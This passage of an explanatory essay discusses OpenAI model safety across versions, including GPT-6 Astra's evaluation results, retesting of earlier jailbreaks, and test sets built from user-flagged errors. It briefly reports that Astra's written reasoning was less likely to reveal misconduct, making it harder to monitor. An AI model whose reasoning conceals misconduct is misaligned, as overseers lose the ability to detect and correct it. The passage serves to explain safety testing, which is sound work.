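Successive versions don't have to become less safe. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every test of how safely it handled difficult requests, and it was less likely to refuse harmless ones. However, it was harder to monitor because its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct. OpenAI changed many parts of its training at once, from the pre-training data to the grading of answers, so this result is no better evidence about the value of old feedback than the earlier declines are.

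For Astra, OpenAI also tested whether jailbreaks found in previous rounds still worked. The GPT-5.5 Instant card describes a similar use of ordinary users' feedback. OpenAI keeps conversations in which users flagged factual errors by earlier models, removes identifying details, and checks whether new models make factual errors in them. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly better on these conversations than GPT-5.3 Instant.

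The woman's question about her missed dose could go into such a set without her name or clinic, and OpenAI could test every new version on it before release. The dangerous answer could still return, but the company would find out before another patient received it.
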